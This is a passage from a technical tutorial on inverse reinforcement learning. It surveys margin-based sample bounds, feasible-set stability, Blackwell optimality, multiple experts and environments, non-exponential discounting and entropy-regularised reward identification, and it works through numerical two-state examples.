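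As β approaches zero, the required number of samples grows without limit. A problem with β = 0.001 needs a hundred times as much data as one with β = 0.01. Regime 2 is the limiting case, with β equal to zero.

An observer rarely knows β in advance, but can check the chosen reward afterwards. The true gaps are at least 1 − ε‖R‖, where ‖R‖ is the size of the chosen reward, and the observer can calculate an upper limit on ε from the number of samples. If ‖R‖ is well below 1/ε, the reward is very likely correct. If the check fails, the observer learns little, because there may be too few samples or the problem may have no margin at all.

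Komanduru and Honorio compared their support vector method with Ng and Russell's linear programme on 60 random MDPs, 30 with five states and five actions and 30 with seven states and seven actions. The discount factor was 0.1 and β was about 0.0032. Both methods received the same estimated transition probabilities, and a trial counted as a success if the resulting reward made the expert's policy optimal under the true probabilities. The support vector method reached 100% success with slightly more samples than they had marked as sufficient, while the linear programme's success rate remained far lower.

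A likely reason is that the linear programme allows gaps of zero and maximises their sum, so its solution can have a gap of zero in one state if that allows a larger gap in another. If the estimated gap is zero, the true gap can easily be negative. The test of success did not favour strictness, since even the zero reward would have passed it. But the researchers had checked that every problem was separable, as their method requires, and a discount factor of 0.1 makes agents very short-sighted.

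These are large amounts of data for such small problems. With five states and five actions, n² log(nk)/β² is about 8 million. The full bound, including constants, is about 700 million samples for 95% confidence, even if α has its highest possible value of 1/5.

Some of this need for samples is unavoidable. *A Lower Bound for the Sample Complexity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Komanduru and Honorio, 2021) constructs a family of problems that are hard for any method. Each problem has two actions. The expert's action leads to every state with equal probability, and the other action shifts those probabilities slightly, in a different way in each problem. A reward that works for one problem fails for all the others, so a method has to identify the problem from the data. Fano's inequality, a result from information theory, limits how often any method can do this. For large n, if there are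 fewer samples than a threshold of order n log n, every method fails at least half the time on a problem drawn at random from the family.

In that result, β must shrink in proportion to n^(−3/2) as the number of states, n, grows. A second version lets β be smaller and gives a threshold of order log n/(n²β²). The upper and lower bounds on the number of samples therefore both grow as 1/β², but for two actions they differ by a factor of about n⁴. With seven states and β = 0.0032, the lower bound is about 370 samples, while n² log(nk)/β² with seven actions is about 19 million.

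Their experiments are consistent with the lower bound but don't show that it is close to the true requirement. They tested five methods on problems with seven states, seven actions and a β of about 0.0032: the support vector method, Ng and Russell's linear programme, a multiplicative-weights method, Bayesian IRL and Gaussian process IRL. They also tested the first two with a β of about 0.0056. Every method succeeded less than half the time when the number of samples was below or near the bound, and success rates began to improve only well above it.

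*Inverse Reinforcement Learning in a Continuous State Space with Formal Guarantees* (Dexter, Bello and Honorio, 2021) extends the idea to states that form a continuous interval. It writes the reward as a weighted sum of standard functions, such as sines and cosines, and fixes the scale by making the absolute weights sum to 1. A computer can't check the gap at infinitely many states, so the algorithm checks it on a grid where every state is within distance c of a grid point. Between grid points the gap can fall at a rate of at most ρ. The tolerance for error is then (β − cρ)/2 rather than β/2, because part of the margin has to cover the unchecked states.

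A small margin requires even more samples in this setting. Under the smoothness assumptions, the number of samples is of order log(1/(βδ))/β³. The extra factor of 1/β arises because a smaller margin also requires describing the transitions in more detail, which means estimating more sines and cosines.

To test the effect of β, Dexter and colleagues generated several random problems with three actions, polynomial transition functions and a discount factor of 0.7. They estimated each problem's β by solving it with nearly exact transitions and dividing 1 by the size of the solution. They then ran 160 trials at each sample size and recorded how often the algorithm returned an approximately optimal reward. β had a significant effect on the number of samples needed, as the theory predicts. The random problems may also have differed in other ways that affect difficulty.

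### When a small error leaves no rewards

These results concern finding one reward that works. An observer who wants to describe all the rewards that fit needs the set to be stable, so that a small error in the model of the environment causes only a small error in the set. *Towards Theoretical Understanding of Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Metelli, Lazzati and Restelli, 2023) proves that the weakly feasible set is stable in this sense and that requiring a margin can destroy this stability.

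They study problems that end after H steps, without discounting, where rewards lie between −1 and 1 and may differ from step to step. To compare two sets of rewards, they take each reward in one set, find the nearest reward in the other, and report the largest distance that results in either direction. The distance between two rewards is their largest difference in any single entry. If the observer knows which actions the expert takes, the distance between the true and estimated feasible sets is at most

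2ρ/(1 + ρ)

where ρ is the largest error in the transition probabilities, added up over next states and multiplied by the number of steps remaining. For a two-step problem with a total error of 0.002 at the first step, ρ is 0.004 and the sets are less than 0.008 apart.

Their example of a margin's effect has a starting state and two final states, one good and one bad. The agent stays in whichever final state it reaches until the end. At the start, the expert takes action a₁, which leads to the good state with probability 1/2 + ε and to the bad one otherwise. The alternative, a₂, leads to each with probability 1/2. The reward is 1 for taking a₁ at the start and −1 for taking a₂. Each later step earns 1 in the good state and −1 in the bad state.

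Taking a₁ gains 2 immediately. It also raises the chance of reaching the good state by ε, which is worth an extra 2ε for each of the H − 1 later steps. The expert's action therefore wins by

2 + 2ε(H − 1)

No reward between −1 and 1 can produce a larger gap here. Now suppose the observer requires this margin but estimates that a₁, like a₂, leads to each final state with probability 1/2. The later rewards then cancel, leaving only the difference between the immediate rewards for a₁ and a₂, which is at most 2. No reward meets the requirement, so the margin-restricted set is empty.

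(The main text of the paper contains two slips. It prints an immediate reward of 0 for both actions, which would give a gap of only 2ε(H − 1), while the appendix has the correct values of 1 and −1. Both places also give the estimated probability as 1/2 − ε, but the appendix's calculation uses 1/2. With 1/2 − ε the set would not be empty, because exchanging the rewards of the two final states would restore the full gap.)

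Metelli and colleagues choose H to be at least 1 + 1/ε, which makes the required gap at least 4 when only 2 is available. With ε = 0.001, the problem lasts 1,001 steps. That length makes ρ greater than 2, so their theorem no longer guarantees that the weakly feasible sets are close. The contrast is clearer in a two-step problem, where the weakly feasible sets are less than 0.008 apart, but the margin-restricted set is still empty because the required gap is 2.002 and the available gap is 2.

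### Why the two results are compatible

The set becomes empty in this example because the observer requires the largest margin that the true environment allows, which leaves no room for error. A smaller required margin leaves some room. In the original two-state example, where rewards depend on the state and their absolute values sum to 1, suppose the observer estimates that moving from A succeeds with probability p and otherwise leaves the agent in A. The largest possible margin is then 2p/(1 + p). If moving always succeeds in the true environment, the largest margin there is 1. An estimate of p = 0.999 lowers it to about 0.9995, so a required margin of 1 leaves no rewards. A required margin of 1/2 leaves some rewards as long as the estimate of p is at least 1/3.

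Komanduru and Honorio leave room for estimation error by assuming that some reward has a true gap of β but requiring only that the reward they find have a true gap of zero or more. They also let the reward be as large as necessary, so a less favourable estimate leads to a larger reward rather than an empty set, as long as the estimated problem remains separable. Metelli and colleagues cap the rewards and require the same margin before and after the error. They also consider the worst case over all problems, including those with arbitrarily small margins, so no fixed amount of data is enough for all of them.

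Another of their examples shows what a positive β prevents. In it, rewards depend only on the state, and no margin is required. The expert's action leads to the good state with probability 1/2 + ε/4, but the observer's estimate is 1/2 − ε/4. The good state must therefore be at least as rewarding as the bad one in the true problem, and at most as rewarding in the estimated problem. The two sets of feasible rewards are at least 1 apart, however small ε is. For rewards of size 1, the largest possible gap between the expert's action and the rest is ε/4, so β can be no larger than that. The estimated probability is wrong by ε/2, which is four times the error that Komanduru and Honorio's argument allows at this largest β. If there had been enough data to bring the error below β/2, the inequality could not have reversed.

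The guarantee therefore depends on a margin the observer must assume or estimate. The largest possible β is easy to estimate once the transitions are known, but it doesn't show how large the gap is in the expert's true reward. Suppose that in the two-state example the expert loses 1 by staying in A and 0.02 by moving out of B, with all other rewards zero. If the rewards are scaled so that their absolute values sum to 1, the smallest advantage gap is just under 0.02. A required margin of 0.05 would then exclude the true reward, however much data the observer had. Metelli and colleagues list as an open question what could replace such gaps as a measure of difficulty when the reward is unknown.

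### Experts who make mistakes

The observer may also have an imperfect record of the expert's policy. If the expert intends one action in each state but occasionally takes another by mistake, an observer who treats every recorded action as optimal may find that only the zero reward and its shaped versions fit the record.

One remedy is to treat the expert's most frequent action in each state as the intended one. If there are two actions and the expert slips 20% of the time, this method picks the wrong action about 6% of the time after five visits to a state. Such errors soon become rare with more visits.

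A minimum gap also helps when we don't know whether the expert plans for its own future mistakes. For example, the shortest path along a cliff edge may be best for a hiker who never stumbles but terrible for one who does. Let η be the probability of a slip in any state, and let G be the loss from the worst single slip, measured by its advantage. Future slips lower the value of any state by at most ηG/(1 − γ), so they change the gap between two actions by at most γηG/(1 − γ). If the smallest gap exceeds this bound, the intended actions are best whether or not the expert plans for its mistakes. With a discount factor of γ = 0.9 and slips 1% of the time, the smallest gap must exceed 9% of G.

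A stricter definition can also help to fill in an incomplete record of the expert's actions. Suppose an observer of the two-state example has seen the expert move from A but never seen it act in B. An expert who also moved from B would alternate between the states forever, and no reward that depends only on the state makes alternating strictly optimal. The observer can therefore conclude that the expert stays in B. Under weak optimality, a constant reward would make either action optimal, so the observer could not infer what the expert does in B.

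## Requiring optimality in more states, discount factors and environments

The inference that the expert stays in B relied on assuming that the expert is optimal even in states like B, where nobody has observed it. One can also require the expert's policy to be optimal for other discount factors or in other environments.

Requiring the expert to be optimal under new conditions does not by itself exclude any reward function, because every reward function has at least one optimal policy in any finite MDP. To exclude some, we also need to specify what the expert would do under those conditions, which we can either observe or assume.

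### States the expert never visits

The usual feasible set contains the rewards for which the expert's action is optimal in every state. *Offline Inverse RL* (Lazzati, Mutti and Metelli, 2024) proposes a weaker requirement for observers who have only recordings. The expert's policy must earn the highest possible expected total reward from the states where it starts. Any reward that meets the usual requirement also meets this one, and the two are equivalent if the expert visits every state.

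Suppose the expert in the two-state example always starts in B, so it stays there and never sees A. Let the reward be 1 for staying in B, 0.9 for staying in A and 0 for moving. The expert's discounted return is 2. If it left B, its best option would be to stay in A forever, which is worth 1.8 on arrival and so 0.9 from B. Staying in B is therefore optimal, and the reward passes the optimality test.

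The same reward fails the every-state test if the expert's policy is to move from A, because moving immediately is worth 1, while staying for one step and then moving is worth 0.9 + ½ = 1.4.

It isn't enough to drop A from the list of states to check. Raise the reward for staying in A to 10. An agent that leaves B once and then follows the expert's policy comes straight back, for a total of only ½, so this deviation still looks bad. But an agent that leaves B and remains in A earns 10. For this reason, the theorem that Lazzati and colleagues prove compares actions in the visited states under every policy that agrees with the expert there, whatever that policy does elsewhere. In the example, this gives

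r(B,move) ≤ 1.5 r(B,stay) − 0.5 r(A,move)

r(B,move) ≤ 2 r(B,stay) − r(A,stay)

Under the first inequality, leaving B and coming straight back does not increase the return. The every-state test already included this inequality. Under the second, leaving B and staying in A does not increase the return.

Theorem 3.6 of Skalse and colleagues characterises what can be inferred about the reward from recorded trajectories when the expert is maximally supportive. The inequality from their theorem on full policies still holds in every state, but in unvisited states any non-empty set of actions may reach equality and so be optimal. Rewards in unvisited states can therefore take almost any value, provided that the actions leading there earn low enough rewards to compensate. For example, if staying in B earns 1, staying in A could earn 100 as long as moving out of B earns less than −98.

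Choosing which actions reach equality in an unvisited state amounts to guessing what the expert would do there. A reward passes the visited-states test exactly when it passes the every-state test for some way of filling in the missing actions. If a reward passes the visited-states test, we can keep the expert's actions in the visited states and fill in actions that are optimal under that reward everywhere else. The reward of 0.9 for staying in A passes the every-state test for an expert who would stay in A. The every-state test excluded it only on the assumption that the expert would move, which no recording that starts in B supports.

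Lazzati and colleagues call optimality in unreached states unnecessary for training an agent that starts where the expert did. It matters more for learning the expert's preferences, because the contested reward makes A nearly as good as B. One could check this reward by putting the expert in A. If the expert moves, the reward of 0.9 fails both tests. In *Repeated Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Amin, Jiang and Singh also object to assuming that a demonstration reveals the whole policy when some states are unreachable. They require only the expected discounted time the expert spends in each state.

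Recordings may also leave gaps in the observer's model of the environment. If nobody has ever left B, the observer doesn't know where moving out of B leads, and the visited-states test depends on knowing this. Lazzati and colleagues therefore aim to find two sets of rewards, one containing only rewards that are certain to be feasible and another containing every reward that might be feasible. The reward for doing what the expert does belongs to the first set, because it makes the expert optimal wherever the unseen moves lead.

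### Discount factors close to 1

An observer who doesn't know the expert's discount factor might want an explanation that doesn't depend on one. Average-reward optimality removes the discount factor and ranks policies by their long-run average reward per step, so it ignores anything that happens only for a limited time. Blackwell optimality keeps discounting but requires a policy to be optimal for every discount factor close enough to 1. *Reducing Blackwell and Average Optimality to Discounted MDPs* (Grand-Clément and Petrik, 2023) describes it as perhaps the most selective criterion for MDPs.

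David Blackwell proved in 1962 that every finite MDP has a policy that is optimal for all discount factors close enough to 1. For two fixed policies and a starting state, the difference in value is a ratio of two polynomials in γ, so it is either zero everywhere or zero at finitely many discount factors. Since there are finitely many deterministic policies and states, the ranking of any two policies stops changing above some discount factor. A policy that is optimal at one discount factor above that point is therefore optimal at all of them.

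Every Blackwell-optimal policy is also average-optimal, but the converse is false. For example, the shaped version of the reward for being in B gives 1 for moving from A, −1 for moving from B and 0 for staying. Every policy then has a long-run average reward of zero, so every policy is average-optimal. But only the expert's policy is Blackwell-optimal, because an agent that moves from A to B and stays there gains 1 and never loses it. *Issues Concerning the Realizability of Blackwell Optimal Policies in Reinforcement Learning* (Denis, 2019) describes a hierarchy of criteria that runs from average-reward optimality to Blackwell optimality. The next criterion after average optimality is bias optimality, which also counts what a policy gains or loses before it settles into its long-run behaviour.

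Both papers are about finding good policies for a known reward. Applied to IRL, Blackwell optimality would make a reward feasible only if the expert's policy is optimal for every discount factor close enough to 1. Consider these rewards:

- r(A,stay) = 0.4
- r(A,move) = 0.6
- r(B,stay) = 0.3
- r(B,move) = 0

With discount factor γ, staying in A has an advantage of 0.3γ − 0.2, and moving out of B has an advantage of 0.3γ − 0.3. At γ = 1/2 these are −0.05 and −0.15, so the reward explains the expert's behaviour. When γ is above 2/3, staying in A becomes the better choice, because 0.4 on every step is worth more than 0.6 once and 0.3 afterwards. When γ is above 3/4, an agent in B should also move to A. The Blackwell-optimal policy therefore chooses the opposite action to the expert in both states, and the definition excludes this reward.

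More generally, the expert's policy is Blackwell-optimal in this environment if staying in B has at least as high an average as either staying in A or alternating:

r(B,stay) ≥ r(A,stay)

r(B,stay) ≥ ½[r(A,move) + r(B,move)]

If either of these is an equality, r(A,move) must also be at least r(B,stay).

All six rewards in the first section's table, including the zero reward, meet these conditions. If rewards depend only on the state, Blackwell optimality excludes no additional rewards here, because both advantages equal γ[r(A) − r(B)] and γ doesn't affect the sign.

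Blackwell optimality also admits some rewards that fail at the original discount factor. If the reward is 1 for staying in B, 0.9 for staying in A and 0 for moving, the expert's policy is optimal in both states exactly when γ is at least 0.9. Blackwell optimality is therefore a stricter definition only if we add it to the original requirement. The next table compares the tests on five rewards.

| Reward | Expert starts in B, γ = ½ | Every state, γ = ½ | Every state, γ close to 1 |
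|---|---|---|---|
| Zero everywhere | Passes | Passes | Passes |
| 1 for being in B | Passes | Passes | Passes |
| 1 for staying in B, 0.9 for staying in A | Passes | Fails | Passes |
| 0.4 and 0.6 in A, 0.3 and 0 in B (stay, then move) | Passes | Passes | Fails |
| 1 for staying in B, 100 for staying in A, −100 for leaving B | Passes | Fails | Fails |

Adding this requirement means assuming that the expert would act the same way if it were more patient, which may be false. In an example that Denis discusses, an agent can stay where it is and collect a small reward ε on every step, or walk H steps to a place where it would collect a reward of 1 on every step. The agent prefers to stay if ε > γ^H. With ε = 0.01 and H = 100, an agent with a discount factor of 0.95 stays, because 0.95¹⁰⁰ is about 0.006. An observer who required Blackwell optimality would exclude the agent's true reward and conclude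 that the distant place is no better than the nearby one.

Denis treats discount factors that produce such behaviour as myopic, which makes sense for a designer who wants the agent to reach the large reward. An observer has no such reason to correct the agent, which may really be impatient.

Grand-Clément and Petrik make the Blackwell test easier to carry out. They prove that every finite MDP has a threshold below 1 such that any policy that is optimal at a discount factor above the threshold is also Blackwell-optimal. In the example with 0.4 and 0.6, the threshold is 3/4. They also derive an upper limit on the threshold for any MDP whose rewards and probabilities are rational numbers, so someone could test a candidate reward at a single discount factor above that limit. Their results do not establish how patient the expert is.

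### Experts with different discount factors

Cao and colleagues used a second policy as evidence instead. They generated a random reward and a random environment with ten states and five actions, then computed the policy of an agent with a discount factor of 0.95. They searched for a reward that would reproduce this policy, starting from six random guesses. The resulting rewards did so almost exactly but differed from the true reward. When they added the policy of an agent with the same reward and a discount factor of 0.25, the search consistently recovered the true reward up to a constant. The remaining errors were about a tenth as large as before.

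Their theorem assumes agents who randomise and take better actions more often, so a policy reveals how large each advantage is as well as its sign. The only unknown left in the feasible-set formula is then the value function:

r(s,a) = (known advantage) + V(s) − γE[V(s′)]

The second agent has the same reward but its own discount factor and value function, which gives another expression for r(s,a). Setting the two expressions equal for every state and action produces SK linear equations in 2S unknown values. If any two solutions differ only by constants, the reward is known up to a constant.

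In the two-state example, suppose we change the first agent's V(A) − V(B) by d and the second agent's by e without breaking any equation. The equations for staying require (1 − γ₁)d = (1 − γ₂)e, and comparing staying with moving gives γ₁d = γ₂e. Adding these gives d = e, and since the discount factors differ, both must be zero.

This result needs the assumption about randomness. At a discount factor of 1/2, the reward for being in B and its shaped version both make the expert's action better by 1/2 in each state. At 0.9, the expert's action is better by 0.9 under the first reward and by 0.1 under the shaped one, so an agent who makes more mistakes when the gap is small would behave differently under the two. An agent who always takes the best action would follow the same policy under both rewards at every discount factor between 0 and 1, so observing any number of such agents with different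 discount factors would not distinguish the rewards.

*Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rolland, Viano et al., 2022) gives a simple condition for two discount factors to be enough in a single environment. If we subtract each action's transition matrix from that of the first action and stack the results, the stacked matrix must have rank S − 1, where S is the number of states. This means the agent's choice of action can affect the expected next value of any non-constant function of the state. The condition holds in the two-state example because staying and moving lead to different states.

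The two experts must also share a reward, but two drivers who differ in patience may well differ in taste too. Solving the equations partly tests this assumption, since they may have no solution if the experts have different rewards.

The observer must also know both discount factors. Yao, Pan and colleagues (2024) studied what happens when the observer doesn't, in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Multiple Planning Horizons*. With the wrong discount factors, there may be no reward that reproduces the experts' policies, which at least reveals the mistake. But there may also be a unique reward that reproduces them and is still incorrect. In a toy problem with two experts, every pair of discount factors tested allowed a unique reward, and about 40% of these rewards performed poorly on new tasks.

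When Yao and colleagues added a third expert and searched all combinations of discount factors in steps of 0.01, only the true combination allowed any reward in each of their three test problems. These were small simulated problems with exact policies. Yao and colleagues note that their algorithm accepts more solutions in practice, because it matches the experts' behaviour only within a tolerance.

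They also adapted Ng and Russell's linear programme to experts who don't randomise. A direct extension could give several experts the same discount factor, which would leave no reason for them to behave differently. To prevent this, they required each expert's action to be strictly better than another expert's in at least one state. The data give this requirement some support, since the experts share a reward and visibly make different choices. On the toy problem, the method estimated discount factors of about 0, 0.35 and 1, which were in the right order but did not exactly match the true values.

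### Agents who change their minds

Blackwell optimality and the identification theorems assume exponential discounting, where each further step of delay reduces a reward's weight by the same proportion. Skalse and Abate (2025), in *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting*, point to extensive evidence that people are better described by hyperbolic discounting, which gives a reward t steps away a weight of 1/(1 + kt). This weight falls quickly at first and more slowly later.

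In their example, buying a gym membership gives a reward of −1, exercising on the next step gives −16, and the benefit on the step after that gives 30. Going home is worth 0 at any point. With k = 1, the full plan is worth −1 − 16/2 + 30/3 = 1 at the start, so it looks worthwhile. Once the agent has the membership, exercising is worth −16 + 30/2 = −1, so the agent would rather go home.

"Optimal" then has several possible meanings. A resolute agent sticks to its original plan and exercises. A naive agent buys the membership but then doesn't exercise, while a sophisticated one foresees this and doesn't buy it. Under exponential discounting, the three definitions coincide.

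An observer who assumed exponential discounting would wrongly conclude that the naive agent doesn't mind paying for a membership it never uses. If going home is worth 0 both before and after the purchase, buying the membership and then going home can be optimal only if the purchase itself is worth at least 0.

Even when an agent's discount function is known, its behaviour may not be enough to predict what an agent with the same reward but a different discount function would do. Skalse and Abate study randomising versions of all three kinds of agent, in environments that always end and where the agent can partly influence which states it reaches. If two discount functions put different weights on the next step's reward, relative to the current one, then for any reward there is another that produces the same behaviour under the first function and different behaviour under the second. This also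 applies to two exponential discounters, so even perfect data on an impatient agent may not determine what it would do if it were more patient.

### Experts in several environments

Changing the environment can distinguish between rewards without any assumption about randomness. In the altered environment from the first section, where "stay" leads from A to B, an expert who takes "stay" in A can't have the shaped reward, but could have the reward for being in B.

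If nobody has observed the expert in the altered environment, requiring its old policy to be optimal in both environments means assuming that it would keep that policy. This requirement would exclude the reward for being in B, a sensible explanation of the expert's behaviour, because "move" now leaves the agent in A. It would still allow the reward for doing what the expert does, which is uninformative.

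Skalse and colleagues prove that combining two sources of data reduces ambiguity whenever each can distinguish some rewards that the other can't. They find that most sources leave similar ambiguities within a single environment, so they suggest using several environments.

For agents who randomise, the equations are the same as for two discount factors, except that the transition probabilities can also differ. Cao and colleagues call a pair of problems value-distinguishing if the two shaping terms can match for every state and action only when at least one of the value functions is constant. Rolland and colleagues gave an equivalent condition that a computer can check directly. Let Pₐ and Qₐ be the transition matrices for action a in the two environments. We form a matrix by placing I − γ₁Pₐ next to I − γ₂Qₐ for each action and stacking the resulting rows. The two experts determine the reward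 up to a constant if and only if this matrix has rank 2S − 1.

The original and altered versions of the two-state example give a matrix with the required rank of 3 when both discount factors are 1/2. Rolland and colleagues also generated 100 random problems with 18 states and five actions, and the matrix had the required rank of 35 every time. In a grid of 100 squares, two experts with the same discount factor were enough when the chance of a random step was 20% in one environment and 40% in the other.

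A tiny error in the estimated transitions can change the rank of the matrix. A safer test uses the second smallest singular value, which measures how far the matrix is from a further drop in rank. In the two-state example with discount factors of 0.5 and 0.9, the estimated transition matrices can be wrong by up to about 0.18 (in spectral norm) and still confirm that the condition holds. The experts need to face clearly different problems, because with discount factors of 0.5 and 0.51 the limit is below 0.009.

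In some environments, behavior never reveals the whole reward. Rolland and colleagues consider exogenous variables, such as the weather, which the agent's actions don't affect. Suppose someone enjoys sunny days. Since no action brings more of them, the extra reward doesn't affect what the person does, and we can't infer it no matter how many experts we observe or in how many climates.

The part of the reward that remains unknown may not matter for predicting behaviour. They prove that every reward compatible with two experts produces optimal behaviour in a third environment if and only if observing an expert there would add no information about the reward. In a grid with wind from varying directions, the reward remained ambiguous however many experts they used. But after four experts with different winds, further experts added no information, and the recovered reward produced the right policy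 under a new wind distribution.

Restricting the form of the reward can also help identify it. In a model of a firm's investment decisions with random productivity, the matrix for two experts had a rank of 552, below the required 799. Once the researchers assumed that the reward was a weighted sum of three known quantities (output, existing capital and investment), they could identify it exactly from the same two experts' behavior.

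Rolland and colleagues list as a limitation the need to observe at least two experts in sufficiently different environments. They suggest that one expert could be enough if its environment changes over time and the expert adapts. Using one expert would remove the worry that two experts have different tastes, but that expert's tastes would have to stay the same.

### Learning over a series of tasks

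Amin and colleagues define a problem they call repeated IRL, in which a person is observed across multiple tasks. The person's unknown reward on states stays the same across tasks, and each task adds its own known reward. In each task, the person acts optimally for the sum of the two. For a driver, the unknown reward might include courtesy to pedestrians, and the task might be to park.

They prove that two unknown rewards lead to the same optimal policies in every possible task if and only if they differ by a constant. Behaviour can therefore reveal the unknown reward, including its scale, but only up to a constant. The scale can be identified because the unknown reward is compared with known task rewards. The zero reward also no longer explains all behaviour, since it predicts that the person will care only about the task reward, which a single demonstration can refute.

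If the learner can choose the tasks, it needs very few demonstrations. It can use one state as a reference, with the reward fixed at zero and no way to leave. In every other state, the person can either stay for ever or go to the reference state. The person stays if the unknown reward plus the task reward in that state is above zero, and leaves if the sum is below zero.

Suppose the unknown reward in some state is 0.3, and the learner knows only that it lies between −1 and 1. With a task reward of 0, the person stays, so the unknown reward is at least 0. With −0.5 the person leaves, and with −0.25 the person stays, so the unknown reward is between 0.25 and 0.5. Each demonstration halves the range, so seven are enough to find the reward to within 0.01. The learner can do this for all states at once, so the number of demonstrations doesn't grow with the number of states.

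Real tasks usually come in whatever order life supplies them. In a second version of the problem, the learner proposes a policy for each task, and the person gives a demonstration only if the proposal falls short of the best possible value by more than ε. The learner keeps an ellipsoid of candidate rewards and acts on the one at its centre. Each mistake rules out at least half of the ellipsoid, and the learner encloses what remains in a new, smaller one. With d + 1 states, the proof limits the number of mistakes to

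2d(d + 1) log(4√d/ε)

For 11 states and ε = 0.1, that is about 1,065 demonstrations. Amin and colleagues also show that the number of mistakes any method makes in the worst case is at least proportional to d log(1/ε).

The learner may stop making those mistakes without knowing the reward. If the same task repeats every day with no added reward, the learner can copy the first demonstration and never make another mistake, while the reward remains as ambiguous as in ordinary IRL. It learns more only when a new task leads it to propose something the person would not have done.

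## Replacing optimality with an objective that rewards randomness

The results on experts with different discount factors depend on the expert randomising and taking better actions more often than worse ones. An ordinary optimal agent has no reason to behave like this, because it gains nothing by sometimes taking a worse action. Soft optimality adds a bonus for randomness to the agent's objective, which gives the agent a reason to do so.

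### The entropy bonus

Entropy measures how random a choice is. If an agent takes action a in state s with probability π(a|s), the entropy of its choice is the sum of −π(a|s) log π(a|s) over all actions, where log is the natural logarithm. An agent that always takes the same action has zero entropy. With two actions, an 80/20 split has an entropy of 0.50, and an even split has the maximum, 0.69.

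A soft-optimal policy maximises the expected discounted sum of the reward plus λ times the entropy. The temperature λ > 0 sets how much reward the agent will give up for randomness.

To find this policy, let v(s) be the most an agent can achieve from state s, with the bonuses included. Taking action a and then continuing in the best way is worth

Q(s,a) = r(s,a) + γE[v(s′)]

In each state, the agent picks the probabilities that maximise its average Q plus λ times the entropy. Raising the probability of action a slightly changes this total at a rate of Q(s,a) − λ log π(a|s) − λ. At the best mixture, the rate is the same for every action, since otherwise the agent could gain by shifting probability from one action to another. The probabilities must therefore be proportional to exp(Q(s,a)/λ):

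π(a|s) = exp(Q(s,a)/λ) / Σ exp(Q(s,b)/λ)

where the sum runs over all actions b. This is the softmax policy. It takes every action with positive probability. Putting it back into the objective gives the soft Bellman equation:

v(s) = λ log Σ exp(Q(s,b)/λ)

Each reward now has exactly one optimal policy. For a given v, only one mixture is best in each state, because the average of two different mixtures always has more entropy than the average of their entropies. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL* (Kang, 2026) also shows that only one v solves the equation. If two candidates for v differ by at most d in any state, their Q values differ by at most γd. The right-hand side of the soft Bellman equation never changes by more than the largest change in Q, so applying it to both candidates brings them within γd of each other. Applying it to two solutions leaves both unchanged, so the distance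 between them must be zero.

If the reward is zero everywhere and every state has the same number of actions, all actions have the same Q-value and the agent chooses uniformly at random. The zero reward, like any other constant reward, therefore fits only a uniformly random expert. Kim, Shiragur and colleagues (2021) complain in *Reward Identification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that IRL papers often cite the constant reward as an explanation of any behaviour, which gives the false impression that the problem is hopeless under every objective.

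Observations can now be evidence against the zero reward. Suppose an expert takes its usual action on 16 of 20 visits to a state. This record is about 47 times as probable under an 80/20 policy as under a uniform one.

### The rewards that fit a given policy

Taking logarithms of the softmax policy gives λ log π(a|s) = Q(s,a) − v(s). Writing out Q and rearranging gives the characterisation that Cao and colleagues proved:

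r(s,a) = λ log π(a|s) + v(s) − γE[v(s′)]

The formula works for any function v of the state. Adding γE[v(s′)] to the resulting r gives Q(s,a) = λ log π(a|s) + v(s). The right-hand side of the soft Bellman equation is then v(s) plus λ times the logarithm of the sum of the action probabilities. The probabilities sum to 1, so the logarithm is zero and the right-hand side equals v(s). Therefore v is the soft value function for r, and π is the soft-optimal policy.

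This is the feasible-set formula from the first section with the unknown penalty ζ(s,a) replaced by −λ log π(a|s), which an observer can measure. The action's frequency now fixes the penalty, so the set shrinks from SK dimensions to S, one for each value of v.

Take the two-state example again, with γ = 1/2 and λ = 1, and suppose that the expert takes its usual action (moving from A, staying in B) with probability 0.8. The logarithms of 0.8 and 0.2 are −0.22 and −1.61. With v(A) = 0 and v(B) = 2, the formula gives

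- r(A,move) = −0.22 + 0 − 1 = −1.22
- r(A,stay) = −1.61 + 0 − 0 = −1.61
- r(B,stay) = −0.22 + 2 − 1 = 0.78
- r(B,move) = −1.61 + 2 − 0 = 0.39

In B, staying has a Q of 0.78 + 1 = 1.78 and moving has a Q of 0.39. Their exponentials are 5.91 and 1.48, which sum to 7.39, or e². So v(B) is 2, as chosen, and the probability of staying is 5.91/7.39 = 0.8. In A, the exponentials of the Q values are 0.8 for moving and 0.2 for staying, so v(A) is 0 and the expert moves with probability 0.8.

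### Choosing one reward by convention

The simplest choice is v = 0, which makes the reward λ log π(a|s). *Efficient Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (Van der Laan, Bibaut and Kallus, 2026) shows that this reward is enough for some purposes, such as measuring how much better one policy is than another. The difference in value between two policies is the same under all compatible rewards, because these rewards differ only by potential shaping. In the example, for an agent in B, always staying there is worth 2.77 more than leaving and then remaining in A. Under weak optimality, we could tell only which of the two is better.

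All the compatible rewards also imply the same behavior if the expert loses some of its options, for instance if a doctor can no longer prescribe one of several treatments. They generally imply different behavior if the transitions or the discount factor change.

The reward λ log π is no better a description of what the expert wants than the reward for doing what the expert does. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour, 2026) proves that searching over rewards of this form with a standard IRL method is equivalent to fitting the policy directly to the recordings, so the reward found this way only restates the policy.

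Economists usually pick a reward by naming an anchor action in each state and setting its reward to a known value, often zero. Thierry Magnac and David Thesmar showed in 2002 that this determines all the other rewards. As Kang sets out the proof, a zero reward for the anchor action turns the formula into an equation for v alone:

v(s) = γE[v(s′)] − λ log π(anchor|s)

where s′ is the state that follows the anchor action. If staying is the anchor in both states, v(A) = ½v(A) + 1.61, so v(A) = 3.22, and similarly v(B) = 0.45. The formula then gives 2.77 for moving from A and −2.77 for moving from B.

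Van der Laan and colleagues generalise this to any rule that fixes the average reward in each state under some reference policy. Their version includes both anchor actions and the rule that the rewards in each state sum to zero. *Statistical analysis of Inverse Entropy-regularized Reinforcement Learning* (2025) instead selects the compatible reward with the smallest average square, weighted by how often the expert takes each action in each state over the long run.

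All six rewards in the next table fit the 80/20 expert exactly.

| Convention | A, stay | A, move | B, stay | B, move |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| v = 0 | −1.61 | −0.22 | −0.22 | −1.61 |
| Staying earns 0 | 0 | 2.77 | 0 | −2.77 |
| Moving earns 0 | −0.92 | 0 | 0.92 | 0 |
| Rewards in each state sum to 0 | −0.69 | 0.69 | 0.69 | −0.69 |
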